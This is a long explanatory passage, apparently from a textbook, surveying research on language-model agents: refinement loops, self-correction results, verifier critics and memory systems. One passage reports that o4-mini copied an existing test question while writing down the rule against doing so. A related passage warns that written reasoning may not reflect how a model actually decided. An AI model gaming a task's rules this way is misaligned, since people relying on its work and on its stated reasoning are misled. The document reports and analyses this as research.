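Thoughts helped most in the household game and the shop, where the agent must track a long series of actions. On HotpotQA, reasoning alone did slightly better than ReAct, and Yao and colleagues read a sample of answers to find out why. Made-up facts caused 56% of the failures in reasoning alone and none in ReAct, which could look things up. But reasoning errors caused 47% of ReAct's failures, against 16% for reasoning alone, and ReAct sometimes got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions. Another 23% of its failures followed a search that returned nothing useful.

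In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) doubted that the content of the thoughts mattered much. They edited the worked examples, which contain thoughts, in ReAct prompts for ALFWorld. GPT-4's success rate rose from 23.3% to 43.3% when they moved all the thoughts to the start of each example, and to 36.6% when they instead replaced the thoughts with a stock phrase unrelated to the task. Success fell sharply when the examples came from a different kind of household task, so they concluded that the agent was mostly imitating similar examples.

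Their results for Claude Opus fit this less well. It scored 56.6% with ordinary thoughts and only 30% with the stock phrase. The GPT-4 and Claude scores are all multiples of one thirtieth, so each setting probably had about 30 games, and a ten-point gap could easily be chance.

The loop is now standard, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, describes it as one of the harness's functions.

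### The refinement loop

An agent can also use written reasoning to improve a whole answer, such as a plan or a program, before anyone else sees it. The loop has five steps:

1. The model writes a draft.
2. Something checks the draft against the constraints.
3. The harness adds the result of the check to working memory as text.
4. The model reads the task, the draft and the feedback, and writes a new draft.
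5. The harness stops when the draft passes or when the agent has used up its rounds. Otherwise it returns to the check.

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, write the redrafting step as

$$y_{t+1} = \mathcal{M}\big(p_{\text{refine}} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_0 \,\|\, fb_0 \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, y_t \,\|\, fb_t\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the model, $p_{\text{refine}}$ is the instruction to revise, $x$ is the task, $y_t$ is draft number $t$ (counting from zero), $fb_t$ is the feedback on that draft, and $\|$ joins texts end to end. The input includes every earlier draft with its feedback, which should help the model avoid repeating a mistake. The input grows with each round, so a long loop eventually needs compaction, which replaces old text with a shorter version.

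### A trip that passes on the third draft

In this invented example, modelled on the requests in a travel-planning test, a traveller wants to leave Washington on 13 March, return on 17 March, visit at most two cities and spend at most $1,400. The harness gives the model a list of flights, buses and hotels with their prices. After each draft, a short program checks the dates, counts the cities and adds up the costs.

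| | Draft 1 | Draft 2 | Draft 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Charleston, Savannah, Wilmington | Charleston, Savannah | Charleston, Savannah |
| Dates | 13–17 March | 14–17 March | 13–17 March |
| Transport | $440 | $370 | $370 |
| Hotels | $700 | $530 | $600 |
| Meals, at $60 a day | $300 | $240 | $300 |
| Activities | $120 | $120 | $120 |
| Total | $1,560 | $1,260 | $1,390 |
| Failed checks | Cities, budget | Dates | None |

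The first draft has one city too many and costs $160 too much. In the second, the model drops Wilmington and saves more money by leaving a day later, which breaks a rule that the first draft followed. The program therefore has to run every check on every draft, not only the checks that the previous draft failed.

If the third draft only restored the missing day, with another night in the same $190 hotel in Charleston, the trip would cost $1,510 and fail the budget check again. So the model restores the day and moves both Charleston nights to a $130 hotel.

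At each point, working memory holds the following:

| When | What working memory holds |
|---|---|
| Before draft 1 | The request, the price list and the three limits |
| Before draft 2 | The same, plus draft 1 and the feedback "Three cities; the limit is two. Total $1,560; $160 over budget." |
| Before draft 3 | The same, plus draft 2 and the feedback "Trip starts on 14 March; it should start on 13 March." |
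| At the end | The same, plus draft 3 and a message that all checks passed |

The harness then returns the third draft.

### Feedback from the model itself

In this example, a program checked the answer. In Self-Refine, the model that wrote the draft also writes feedback on it, then revises it in a separate call. Madaan and colleagues tested this with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on seven tasks, for up to four rounds.

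Self-Refine worked well on tasks where a draft can fall short in many visible ways. When GPT-4 had to write a sentence using 20 to 30 given concepts, refinement raised its score from 15% to 45%. In conversation, evaluators preferred its refined replies to its first replies 74.6% of the time. Specific feedback mattered for some tasks. When ChatGPT had to reverse the sentiment of a review, it scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none. For making code faster, the scores were much closer, at 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8 respectively.

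Self-Refine barely improved GPT-4's maths score, which rose from 92.9% to 93.1%. When ChatGPT reviewed its own solutions, it said everything looked good in 94% of cases. A wrong line in a tidy calculation is harder to spot than a missing concept. The gains exceeded five points when an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong.

### Feedback from tools

*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) gives the model tools for checking its drafts. For a factual question, the model writes a search query, reads a short extract from the top web page, and writes a critique of its answer based on that extract. For a maths problem, it writes a program and receives its output. It then revises its answer for up to three rounds, stopping early if the answer stays the same twice in a row.

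To find out what the tools contributed, Gou and colleagues also ran the loop with the search engine removed, so that the model had to make up its own evidence. These are ChatGPT's results on 500 questions from each set, as the percentage of answers that matched exactly:

| Question set | First answer | Revised without search | Revised with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ | 51.8 | 55.2 | 62.0 |
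| TriviaQA | 72.9 | 73.5 | 75.1 |
| HotpotQA | 32.7 | 33.1 | 40.3 |

Most of the improvement came from the search engine, which supplied facts the model lacked or had wrong. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the tool mattered less. ChatGPT's score rose from 72.5% to 77.0% when it revised without running its programs and to 78.2% when it ran them. An older model, text-davinci-003, got worse on AmbigNQ when it revised without search.

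CRITIC's model still decides what the tool's output means. It can search for the wrong thing or misread the result.

### Feedback from a verifier

In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) have the model propose plans and leave the checking to outside programs, called critics. The critics should be sound, meaning that they never pass a plan that breaks the rule they check. If they are, the system never returns such a plan, however bad the model is at planning. It can still fail to return anything, since it depends on the model eventually proposing a plan that works.

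Many researchers had expected models to be good critics of their own work because checking a solution is usually easier than finding one. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that this is true for an algorithm that works through the problem. If a model answers by recalling similar text, they argue, the difficulty of the problem doesn't matter, and there is no reason to expect its critiques to be better than its plans.

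They support this with a block-stacking test in which Claude 3 Opus solved 356 of 600 problems, but none after the researchers disguised the names of the actions and objects, a change that doesn't affect a conventional planning program. In a graph-colouring test, GPT-4 was no better at checking solutions than at finding them. When it critiqued its own answers in a loop, it did worse than with a single attempt because it rejected some correct colourings and moved on to wrong ones.

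These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results are weak evidence about what current models can plan. The case for sound critics doesn't depend on these results, because even a very good planner sometimes makes mistakes, and a program that adds up prices will always catch a plan that goes over budget.

*Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (Gundawar, Verma and colleagues, 2024) tests the design on 180 travel requests, such as a three-day trip from Washington to Myrtle Beach for $1,400. A format critic first checks that a program can read the plan. Other critics then check common-sense rules, such as not repeating a restaurant, and the traveller's limits, such as the budget. The harness combines all the errors the critics find into one message and asks the model for a new plan, up to ten times. GPT-4-Turbo's success rate rose from 4.4% to 20.6%, or from 8 trips to 37. GPT-3.5-Turbo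 went from no successful trips to nine. It planned five successfully with only the common-sense critics, three with only the critics for the traveller's limits, and two with only the format critic.

Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, repeated the travel test with newer models and added three others, again with up to ten rounds:

| Percentage solved | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with critics | Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with critics |
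|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full travel itinerary | 8.3 | 23.9 | 4.4 | 25.0 |
| Route through several cities | 3.4 | 40.0 | 39.4 | 47.0 |
| Meeting friends around a city | 49.1 | 59.8 | 57.1 | 69.5 |
| Finding a time for a meeting | 56.1 | 83.3 | 72.9 | 88.8 |

The paper prints one of the revision prompts, which GPT-4o-mini received after its plan for the Myrtle Beach trip failed. The plan included a room that required a longer stay and a breakfast on day three that wasn't in the data. The prompt contained the original instructions and data, the whole failed plan and a numbered list of these two problems.

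The critics in both studies came from the benchmark's own scoring code, so no plan could pass the critics and then fail the test. This is fairer than giving the model an answer key, since anyone planning a real trip can also add up the prices. Every failure came from the model running out of rounds, which happened on about three-quarters of the full itineraries. In those cases, a user would at least know that the system had no valid plan. The loop checks only rules that someone has written as a program, so it can't check whether the traveller would enjoy the trip.

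The experiments also show which contents of working memory help the model revise. On the meeting-time test, GPT-4o-mini did consistently worse when the feedback was only that the time didn't work than when it listed what was wrong. Listing only the first problem worked about as well as listing all of them. Keeping up to about ten earlier failed plans in the prompt helped, but adding the critics' comments on those plans made little difference.

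Removing rejected options helped GPT-4o even more. When a critic rejected a hotel, the harness could delete it from the data in later prompts, since a hotel with a seven-night minimum, for example, will never suit a five-day trip. This raised GPT-4o's success on full itineraries from 21.1% to 36.1%, though GPT-4o-mini barely improved.

Other agents get their feedback from different sources. STEP's Evaluator checks actions against remembered rules, so it is only as reliable as those rules. Voyager uses a language model to judge whether a program achieved its goal in the game.

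### Can a model correct itself without outside help?

The strongest challenge to self-critique came from Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They asked a model to answer a question, then to review its answer and report any problems, and then to answer again in light of the review. They did this for up to two rounds, with no tools and no hint about whether the answer was right. These are some of the results, as the percentage of correct answers:

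| Model and test | First answer | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA (multiple choice) | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| Llama 2 70B, GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |

Earlier papers had found that the same kind of loop helped, which Huang and colleagues traced to the stopping rule. Those papers used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so the model revised only wrong answers. With this rule, GPT-3.5's score on CommonSenseQA rose to 89.7%.

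Simple arithmetic explains most of the difference. Let $a$ be the share of first answers that are right, $r$ the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and $h$ the share of right answers that it spoils. The change in the score is

$$\Delta = (1-a)\,r - a\,h$$

Stopping at every correct answer sets $h$ to zero, so the score can't fall. The model also gets feedback when it is wrong, which helps a lot on a multiple-choice test. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so two random guesses among the remaining four would fix half of GPT-3.5's wrong answers and raise its score to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached.

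The formula also shows why revision is risky for a model that is already accurate. GPT-4 got 4.5% of the GSM8K questions wrong. Even if it had fixed all of those errors, changing more than 4.7% of its right answers to wrong ones would have lowered its overall accuracy.

Some of Huang and colleagues' results are less dramatic than the table suggests. They tested GPT-4 on only 200 questions from each set, so it got just eight fewer right after one round. The wording of the review request also mattered. When they asked GPT-4-Turbo to verify whether its answer was correct and explain, its GSM8K score fell by half a point, or one question.

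They also criticised Self-Refine. In its task of writing a sentence with many given concepts, only the feedback prompt made clear that the sentence must include all of them. When Huang and colleagues moved this requirement into the first prompt, a single call scored 81.8, compared with 67.0 for seven calls in the original Self-Refine result. Refining the better first draft lowered the score to 75.1. A fair comparison also has to account for the number of responses. When several copies of a model debated a maths problem and produced nine responses in total, they scored 83.0%, while a majority vote over nine separate answers scored 88.2%.

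The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Madaan and colleagues had also found no real gain in maths, and Gou and colleagues had found that revision without tools sometimes made answers worse. The two sides still disagree about how often a model can recognise its own mistakes, which depends on the model, the task and the prompt.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, measured the effects of revision in 29 models with public weights. Llama 3.1 8B improved by 25.5 points on GSM8K when it revised without outside help, even though it changed 19.1% of its right answers to wrong ones. A model can't fix more answers than it got wrong, so these figures imply that fewer than 63% of its first answers were right. That left many errors to fix, and a better first prompt might have produced some of the same gain. Zhang treats revision as the harness's choice: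 it can always keep the first answer, always accept the revision, or use a small trained gate to decide when to revise. The gate helped in some settings, but a fixed rule did better in others.

### Models trained to reason at length

Since late 2024, developers have trained models to write long reasoning before they answer, and the models often review their work as they reason. This might make them better at catching their own errors.

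Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, tested eight reasoning models on five sets of maths problems. They used another model to find each candidate answer in the reasoning, and counted everything after the first one as reflection. More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and usually under 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took up between 16.8% and 47.8% of the text but added only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points of accuracy. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

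This measure, the share of all reflections that fix something, probably understates how much these models correct themselves. It leaves out mistakes that a model corrects before reaching its first answer. Reflections that confirm a right answer also lower the share, though they aren't failures. The share of wrong first answers that reflection fixes would be a better measure of self-correction.

Kang and colleagues also trained two small models on reasoning with either one or six candidate answers per problem. The models trained on more reflection scored about 4 points higher, but nearly all of the gain came from better first answers. So training on reflection can help even if the model rarely changes its first answer.

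Answers that must meet many requirements at once leave more room for improvement. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gave 34 models up to five turns on each of 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including essay questions from the California bar exam. Each problem had a checklist of about ten criteria. When the models had to find the gaps themselves, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 percentage points to reach 31.3%, and DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1. When the models were told which criteria they had missed, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 79.7 points to reach 98.4%.

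The second result overstates the models' ability, because a list of missing points gives away much of the answer. The first may understate it, since a model can write a good essay without guessing every point on a hidden checklist. But the gap suggests that these models were far better at making a requested change than at working out what to change. They could work out what to change in some areas. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 improved its own answers to problems from the AIME, a maths competition.

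*Illusions of reflection* (2025) found something similar on an open-ended task. Reflection raised the pass rate for every model, but in 85% of 567 attempts the model repeated the type of mistake it had made before. In one case, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote down the rule against copying existing test questions while choosing one to copy. Reasoning models gained less from reflection than other models, though the difference could be due to chance. According to *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), such models also gain little from extra rounds of correction because they already do some checking in their first answer.

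A model may be especially bad at finding faults in its own reasoning. In *RiddleBench* (2025), QwQ 32B recognised flawed reasoning 44.1% of the time when another model had written it, but only 17.3% when the reasoning was its own. This looks like a bias towards its own work, but it could also reflect the difficulty of the riddles. QwQ's own mistakes are on riddles it finds hard, so it might have done badly on them whoever had written the reasoning.

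Most of these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may be better at finding their own errors. For now, an agent that can run a test, look something up or add up a budget should do so before asking the model whether its draft looks right. Without such a check, a second pass is more likely to help when the first answer is weak.

### Reasoning that the model doesn't write down

Both the model and a person can read the working memory used in the refinement loop. Sumers and colleagues call text the "de facto" internal representation of a language agent. Yao and colleagues considered this readability one of ReAct's advantages, since a person could follow the agent's thoughts and edit them to correct its behaviour.

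Recent models solve more problems without writing their reasoning down. Researchers at OpenAI reported in November 2026 that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. If so, the ability will probably keep growing as developers build better models.

An agent should write down the options it rejects and its reasons, even when the model could reach its answer without doing so, because the harness can pass on only the reasoning that the model writes. Suppose a model silently rules out two hotels because of their cleaning fees and writes down only the name of a third. If the third hotel is full, the next call has no record of the fees, and the agent may try the other two again.

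An agent's notes may not be a full account of why it acted. Editing a written thought may not change the next action if the model reached its decision some other way. A model can also write down a rule and break it anyway, as o4-mini did when it copied a question. A program that checks the price and dates of a trip avoids this problem because it uses only the plan.

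## How does an agent turn experience into written notes?

At the end of a task, the harness can most easily save the transcript, a complete log of what the agent read, wrote and did. The transcript is accurate but long, and most of it is never needed again. An agent that boils water with a lighter might leave forty lines of commands and replies, which a later agent perhaps needs only as a one-sentence summary. To learn, the agent has to work out that sentence, store it, and correct it when new experience contradicts it.

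*Mem0* (2025) describes a simple way to write notes, taken from LoCoMo, an earlier framework for long conversations. After each session, the agents write a summary. They also turn the dialogue into short factual statements about each speaker and store each statement with a reference to the lines it came from. The reference makes it easier to check whether the model misread those lines.

### Writing a post-mortem after a failure

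In *Reflexion* (2023), an agent learns from notes on its failed attempts. The agent tries a task, and an evaluator, such as a test or a simple rule, checks whether it succeeded. If the attempt failed, a model reads the transcript and the result and writes a short account of what went wrong and what to try instead. The harness adds this account to the prompt for the next attempt at the same task. It keeps only the latest few accounts, usually three at most, so that the prompt doesn't grow with every failure.

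In ALFWorld, a household game also used to test ReAct, the evaluator was a rule that counted an attempt as a failure if the agent got the same response to the same action more than three times or took more than 30 actions. After 12 rounds of attempts, the agent had completed 130 of 134 tasks, and its success rate was 22 percentage points higher than that of an agent that retried without notes. The gain on HotpotQA was 20 points. On HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, GPT-4's score rose from 80% to 91%.

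On HotpotQA, the harness retried only the wrong answers, so the gain is open to the objection that Huang and colleagues made to several self-correction papers. The HumanEval result is less open to this objection because the agent wrote its own tests and never saw the official ones.

*Reflexion* also tested whether the written lesson added anything to the raw record. On HotpotQA, an agent that reread its last transcript and its own post-mortem gained 8 points more than one that reread only the transcript. For programming, the paper took the 50 hardest HumanEval problems, translated them into another language, Rust, and removed one part of the method at a time:

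| What the agent had | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| A single attempt | 60% |
| Tests, but no written post-mortem | 60% |
| Post-mortems, but no tests | 52% |
| Both | 68% |

The differences are only four problems in each direction, so they are suggestive at best, but they fit the evidence on self-critique. Without tests, the agent couldn't tell whether its program was right, and it sometimes "fixed" a program that already worked.

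Bad tests also hurt performance. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, the method lowered GPT-4's score from 80.1% to 77.1%. About 16% of the MBPP programs that passed the agent's own tests were wrong, compared with about 1% on HumanEval. The method also failed to help in WebShop, where the agent's notes on its failed searches were too vague to act on, and the researchers stopped after four rounds.

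*CoALA* classifies these notes as semantic memory, but *Reflexion* calls them episodic. The notes contain general advice, but the agent uses them only on the task that produced them.

### Comparing failures with successes

*ExpeL* (2023) compares an agent's past attempts to get advice that carries over to new tasks. The agent first works through a set of training tasks, retrying failures as *Reflexion* does, and the harness keeps every transcript. A stronger model then reads the transcripts in two passes. In the first, it compares a failed and a successful attempt at the same task and looks for the difference that mattered. In the second, it looks for what a batch of successes from different tasks have in common.

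The model doesn't write a new list each time. It sees the current list of insights and chooses among four operations:

- Add a new insight, which starts with a count of two.
- Edit an existing insight, which raises its count by one.
- Vote for an insight, which also raises its count by one.
- Vote against an insight, which lowers its count by one.

The harness deletes an insight when its count reaches zero, so a lesson drawn from a fluke disappears after two votes against it unless other attempts have supported it. However, the votes come from a model that reads transcripts, and no test confirms that following the insight would have helped.

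During a new task, the agent's prompt contains the whole list and a few successful transcripts from similar training tasks. With GPT-3.5 as the agent and GPT-4 writing the insights, success rose from 28% to 39% on HotpotQA and from 40% to 59% in ALFWorld. Some of the advice also transferred to FEVER, the claim-checking test, where the agent scored 70% with HotpotQA insights that a model had adapted, against 63% for plain ReAct.

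The quality of the insights depended on who wrote them and what material they worked from. On HotpotQA, the agent scored only 32% with insights written by GPT-3.5, and the same with insights the researchers wrote by hand. It scored 29%, barely better than with no insights, when the insight-writer saw the agent's own explanations of its failures as well as the transcripts. Those explanations are guesses, and a model that treats a wrong guess as evidence may build a general rule on it.

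*Hindsight is 20/20* (2025) similarly argues that later memory systems blur the line between evidence and inference. Its system, Hindsight, keeps world facts, agent experiences, summaries and beliefs in four separate stores. It gives each belief a confidence score and updates the score as new evidence comes in.

### Keeping the case or the lesson

ExpeL gives its agent both general insights and transcripts of similar tasks, so removing one shows what the other contributes. On HotpotQA, the agent scored 36% with only the insights and 31% with only the transcripts. On ALFWorld, it scored roughly 50% with only the insights and 55% with only the transcripts. The combination did best on both. ExpeL explains the difference by what each test requires. Questions that involve several facts benefit from general habits, such as breaking up a search, while household tasks benefit from a worked sequence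 of actions to copy.

Cases and lessons also fail in different ways. A transcript of boiling water on a stove keeps every detail, including that the substance was water and the stove worked, so a careful reader can see why the same steps might not work for gallium. But it takes up a lot of the context window and helps only with similar tasks. A lesson is short enough to read at every step, but it can lose the conditions that made it true, as CLIN's stove lesson did.

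An agent can write a lesson together with its conditions and the case that supports it. The note is longer, but a later reader can judge whether the lesson applies.

### Adding, updating and deleting facts

Once the store has more than a few notes, a new note often overlaps with an old one. An agent that only adds notes will eventually have several versions of the same fact, some of them wrong.

Mem0, a memory system for chat assistants, handles this one fact at a time. After each exchange, a model extracts candidate facts from the new messages, with a summary of the conversation and the last ten messages for context. For each candidate, the harness uses embeddings to find the ten most similar memories in the store. It shows them to the model, which chooses to add, update, delete or do nothing. Here is an invented example, in which the store already contains "The stove is broken":

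| New fact | Operation | What happens to the store |
|---|---|---|
| The lighter is in the left-hand drawer | Add | It gains a second entry |
| The stove has been broken since Monday and a part is on order | Update | The fuller statement replaces the old one |
| The stove works again | Delete | The old entry goes, because the new fact contradicts it |
| The hob won't light | Nothing | It stays the same |

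The method works only if the search finds the right neighbours. If the new fact is "The repairer came on Tuesday", its embedding may not lie close to that of "The stove is broken", in which case both facts will stay. Deleting also removes history, so after the third row the assistant can't answer a question about when the stove was out of order. A variant of Mem0 that stores facts as a graph avoids this by marking old links as invalid instead of removing them.

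In *Mem0*'s main test, on questions about long conversations, another model judged 66.9% of its answers correct, compared with 52.9% for ChatGPT's memory feature and 72.9% when the model was given the entire conversation. The conversations were about 26,000 tokens long, which fits easily into a context window, so Mem0's advantage over using the full conversation was speed and cost. It used about 7,000 tokens of memory per conversation, and its slowest answers took about 1.4 seconds, compared with 17 seconds for the full conversation.

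Designers can also limit how much a model may change. *DyadMem* (2026), a benchmark of how agents work with users over time, includes a prompt for updating an assistant's memory at the end of a session. The model may add or delete entries, but it must delete as few as possible. It may delete an entry only if something has replaced, corrected, contradicted or absorbed it, or if the user asked the assistant to forget it. The prompt also explicitly allows the model to make no changes, which is useful because a model asked to edit a list will usually change something.

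### Why rewriting the whole file is risky

Some systems keep all their lessons in a single document and have the model rewrite it after each task. This is simple and lets the model reorganise the lessons as it goes, but each rewrite can lose details. If a model has a 98% chance of keeping a given detail in each rewrite, the chance that the detail survives 60 rewrites is $0.98^{60}$, or about 30%.

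The loss can also happen all at once. *Agentic Context Engineering* (ACE, 2025) followed an agent on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to operate simulated apps. The agent kept its lessons in a document that a model rewrote in full. At step 60, the document had 18,282 tokens, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model compressed the document to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent had scored with no notes. ACE calls this context collapse. It also describes a milder problem, brevity bias, in which a model that repeatedly revises a prompt drifts towards short, generic advice.

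ACE's remedy is to split the document into items and never rewrite it as a whole. Each item has an identifier, a short piece of content (a strategy, a warning or some reusable code) and two counters for how often it has helped or harmed. The work goes in three steps:

1. A model, the Generator, attempts the task and notes which items helped or misled it.
2. Another call, the Reflector, reads the transcript and works out the lessons.
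3. A third, the Curator, writes a few new or changed items, and ordinary code merges them into the document.

Because the merge doesn't use a language model, items that aren't being updated stay exactly as they were. The harness also compares the items' embeddings and removes near-duplicates.

On AppWorld, practice on training tasks with ACE raised the average score of an agent running DeepSeek-V3.1 from 42.4% to 59.4%. GEPA, which evolves a better prompt, reached 46.4%. When the agent instead learned during the test itself, ACE scored 59.5%, and Dynamic Cheatsheet, which uses the kind of rewritten document that had collapsed, scored 51.9%. Without the Reflector and the repeated passes over the training tasks, ACE still scored 55.1%, so most of the gain came from the itemised document and the edits to it.

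These gains depend on feedback. In AppWorld, the agent can see whether its code ran. On a task of labelling financial terms, ACE scored 67.3% when it was not given the correct answers, below the 70.7% the model scored with no notes, so careful editing did not make up for the missing feedback.

### What newer models choose to write down

ExpeL, Mem0 and ACE all build the note-taking procedure into the harness. Another approach is to give the model a folder of files and let it decide what to read and write. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (November 2026) tested this on several generations of Claude models.

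Anthropic defines agent memory more narrowly than CoALA defines learning. It counts only knowledge that Claude gains from experience, such as tasks and conversations with users, and keeps from one session to the next. This excludes weight training, learning from examples within one conversation, and compaction, which only lets the same piece of work continue in a new context window. The study describes four layers of memory: transcripts, notes, wikis built from the notes and documents, and a short text that the harness loads at the start of every session.

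Taking notes is difficult for a model because the future is unknown. Writing down a rule amounts to predicting that the pattern will come up again. One experiment tested this with a database task from the CL-Bench benchmark. Claude answered a series of questions by querying the database. After each attempt, it received the correct answer and could write a note. Each question began in a new session, and only the memory folder carried over.

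A good note-taker would record a failure, guess its cause, test the guess and save the result as a rule. According to 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a Chinese account of the study, each generation of models got further through this sequence. Sonnet 4.6 left untested guesses scattered across files. Opus 4.7 merged its notes into one reference document and marked which facts it had checked. Opus 5 was the first to complete the sequence. Most of its entries included a rule, how the model had verified it, answers to earlier questions, and warnings about problems it had run into.

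The average rewards for the latest models appear in Park's *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기* (2026), a Korean summary:

| Model | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.564 | about 0.82 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 0.644 | 0.833 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.655 | 0.838 |

All three end up at about the same level, and the newest models gain less only because they start higher.

Anthropic also found that telling Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 they had a memory folder was enough for them to use it well. When Anthropic told them to record only failures, both lost most of the benefit of having a memory. This is probably because the instruction excluded confirmed rules and correct answers to earlier questions, which are often the most useful notes.

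Sonnet 4.6, an older model, read its memory less than half the time before answering, and it rarely tested its guesses. Adding one sentence that told it to read the files first and then test its hypotheses explicitly nearly doubled its score. Sonnet 5 reads its memory first about nine times in ten without being told to.

Anthropic's two results come from different instructions, so they don't show that instructions help old models and hurt new ones. One instruction restricted what the model could save, and the other told it to do something useful that it was skipping. A restriction on saving might well have hurt Sonnet 4.6 too. Anthropic now tells its newest models to make a note when someone asks them to or when something is clearly worth keeping, and otherwise lets them decide what to save.

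### 413 files against ten

Anthropic ran a longer test with *Pokémon Red*, a 1990s video game that takes many hours and has eight badges to mark progress. Each model had a folder for its notes. Anthropic compared the folders of an old model, Sonnet 3.7, and a much newer one, Fable 5, after about 10,000 steps:

| | Sonnet 3.7 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 413 | 10 |
| Folders | 225 | 2 |
| Characters of text | about 978,000 | about 43,400 |
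| Badges won | 1 | 4 |

The character counts come from InternetUA's *Аналіз минулого досвіду. Anthropic навчила Claude бачити сни та виправляти власні помилки* (2026). Some accounts list nine files for Fable 5 because they leave out the overview file at the top.

Sonnet 3.7 saved nearly everything, with a file for each battle, each item it picked up and each character it met. These records kept going out of date as the game changed, and the model spent more and more of its time managing the folder. Around step 10,000, it began building its fourth main set of notes. In the next 17 steps, it created six files, deleted nine and made no moves in the game.

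Fable 5 wrote down only what the game didn't show on screen. It didn't need notes on the player's money and position, which were visible at every turn, but its plans weren't recorded anywhere else. Its overview file held its current goals, its plans for the next big battles and its own rules for using the memory. One folder held routes, and the other held what it had learned about how the game works.

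One of those lessons came after seven balls in a row failed to catch a Magikarp, which is usually easy to catch. Fable 5 wrote that after three or more failures it should change the rhythm of its button presses, and added that doing so had worked at once. The note usefully records the evidence along with the lesson, but the evidence is weak because catching a Pokémon is partly luck, and the eighth ball might have worked anyway.

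The comparison as a whole can't show how much the notes mattered, because Fable 5 is a far stronger model than Sonnet 3.7 and would probably have won more badges with the same notes. The 17 wasted steps are better evidence, since the agent spent them maintaining its notes instead of playing. Opus 5.5 also kept a small set of notes, revised them as it went, and finished the game.

### Going over the notes between tasks

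A note that an agent writes in the middle of a task records what the agent believed at the time. Consolidation lets the agent revise its notes later, when it can see how things turned out. Between tasks, the agent reads old notes and transcripts, corrects mistakes, merges duplicates and writes new notes. Anthropic calls this dreaming, by analogy with the way the human brain replays recent experiences during sleep and turns some of them into lasting knowledge. Its experiments don't test whether agents and brains consolidate memories in the same way. Researchers at UC Berkeley and the company Letta had earlier proposed "sleep-time compute", in which a model uses idle time to reorganise its context.

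In the *Pokémon* runs, one wrong note led to another. The player enters a cave called Mt. Moon from the west and leaves in the east. Near the entrance is a one-way ledge that drops the player back onto the earlier route. Claude used a nearby building, the Pokémon Center, as its landmark. The building is west of the mountain, but Claude noted that it was to the east. So when it walked out, it concluded that Mt. Moon was behind it and recorded the cave as done. A few steps later, it fell off the ledge. Its navigation tool didn't show the drop, and Claude decided that it had walked too far west.

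Anthropic then ran the consolidation step on the folder containing this mistake. Claude compared its notes with the transcript, found the error and corrected the note. With the corrected notes, it walked back to Mt. Moon, crossed it and reached the next city. In the run that kept the wrong note, Claude never reached that city. It fell back to the earlier route three times, said it should stop going in circles, and retreated to a town before the mountain when the harness prompted it to continue.

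This is one pair of runs, and the researchers chose a folder they knew contained an important mistake, so it doesn't show how often consolidation finds errors by itself. It does show why the transcript is worth keeping, because the notes were consistent with each other and rereading them could not have exposed the error. *DyadMem*'s update prompt has this weakness by design. It gives the model only the memories captured from the session and no dialogue, so the model can spot a contradiction between two memories but not between a memory and what the user said.

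### Building a wiki from the records

Consolidation can also produce new documents. In Anthropic's largest experiment, agents running Opus 5 read about 350,000 internal files (some 420 million tokens) from Stainless, a software company that Anthropic had bought. Over 128 sessions, they wrote a wiki of linked pages, checked its statements against the files and merged overlapping pages. Each session continued from the last, and the agents coordinated through a shared log.

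Anthropic then asked 25 questions about the collection and scored the answers against a list of criteria:

| What the agent could use | Criteria met |
|---|---|
| Wiki after 2 sessions | 13% |
| Wiki after 128 sessions | 48% |
| Search of the original files | 53% |
| Search and the wiki after 128 sessions | 61% |

Even after 128 sessions, the wiki alone did worse than plain search, so it can't replace the originals, and it worked best as a guide to them. With the wiki and search together, the agent also used about 20,000 fewer tokens per question, which would eventually offset some of the tokens used to build the wiki. How many questions that would take depends on how many tokens the 128 sessions used. With only 25 questions, the gap between 53% and 61% could be partly chance.

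The gain from a wiki seems to depend on whether an answer is spread over several documents. On 24 questions about company mergers, more than half of which needed information from more than one file, an agent with a wiki scored 87% and one with only search scored 73%. In another legal task, where a search could usually find each point in a single file, the wiki made no clear difference. In a third, Claude did not condense its sources, and turned ten documents totalling 115 kilobytes into 68 wiki pages totalling 203 kilobytes.

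### Keeping the top layer small

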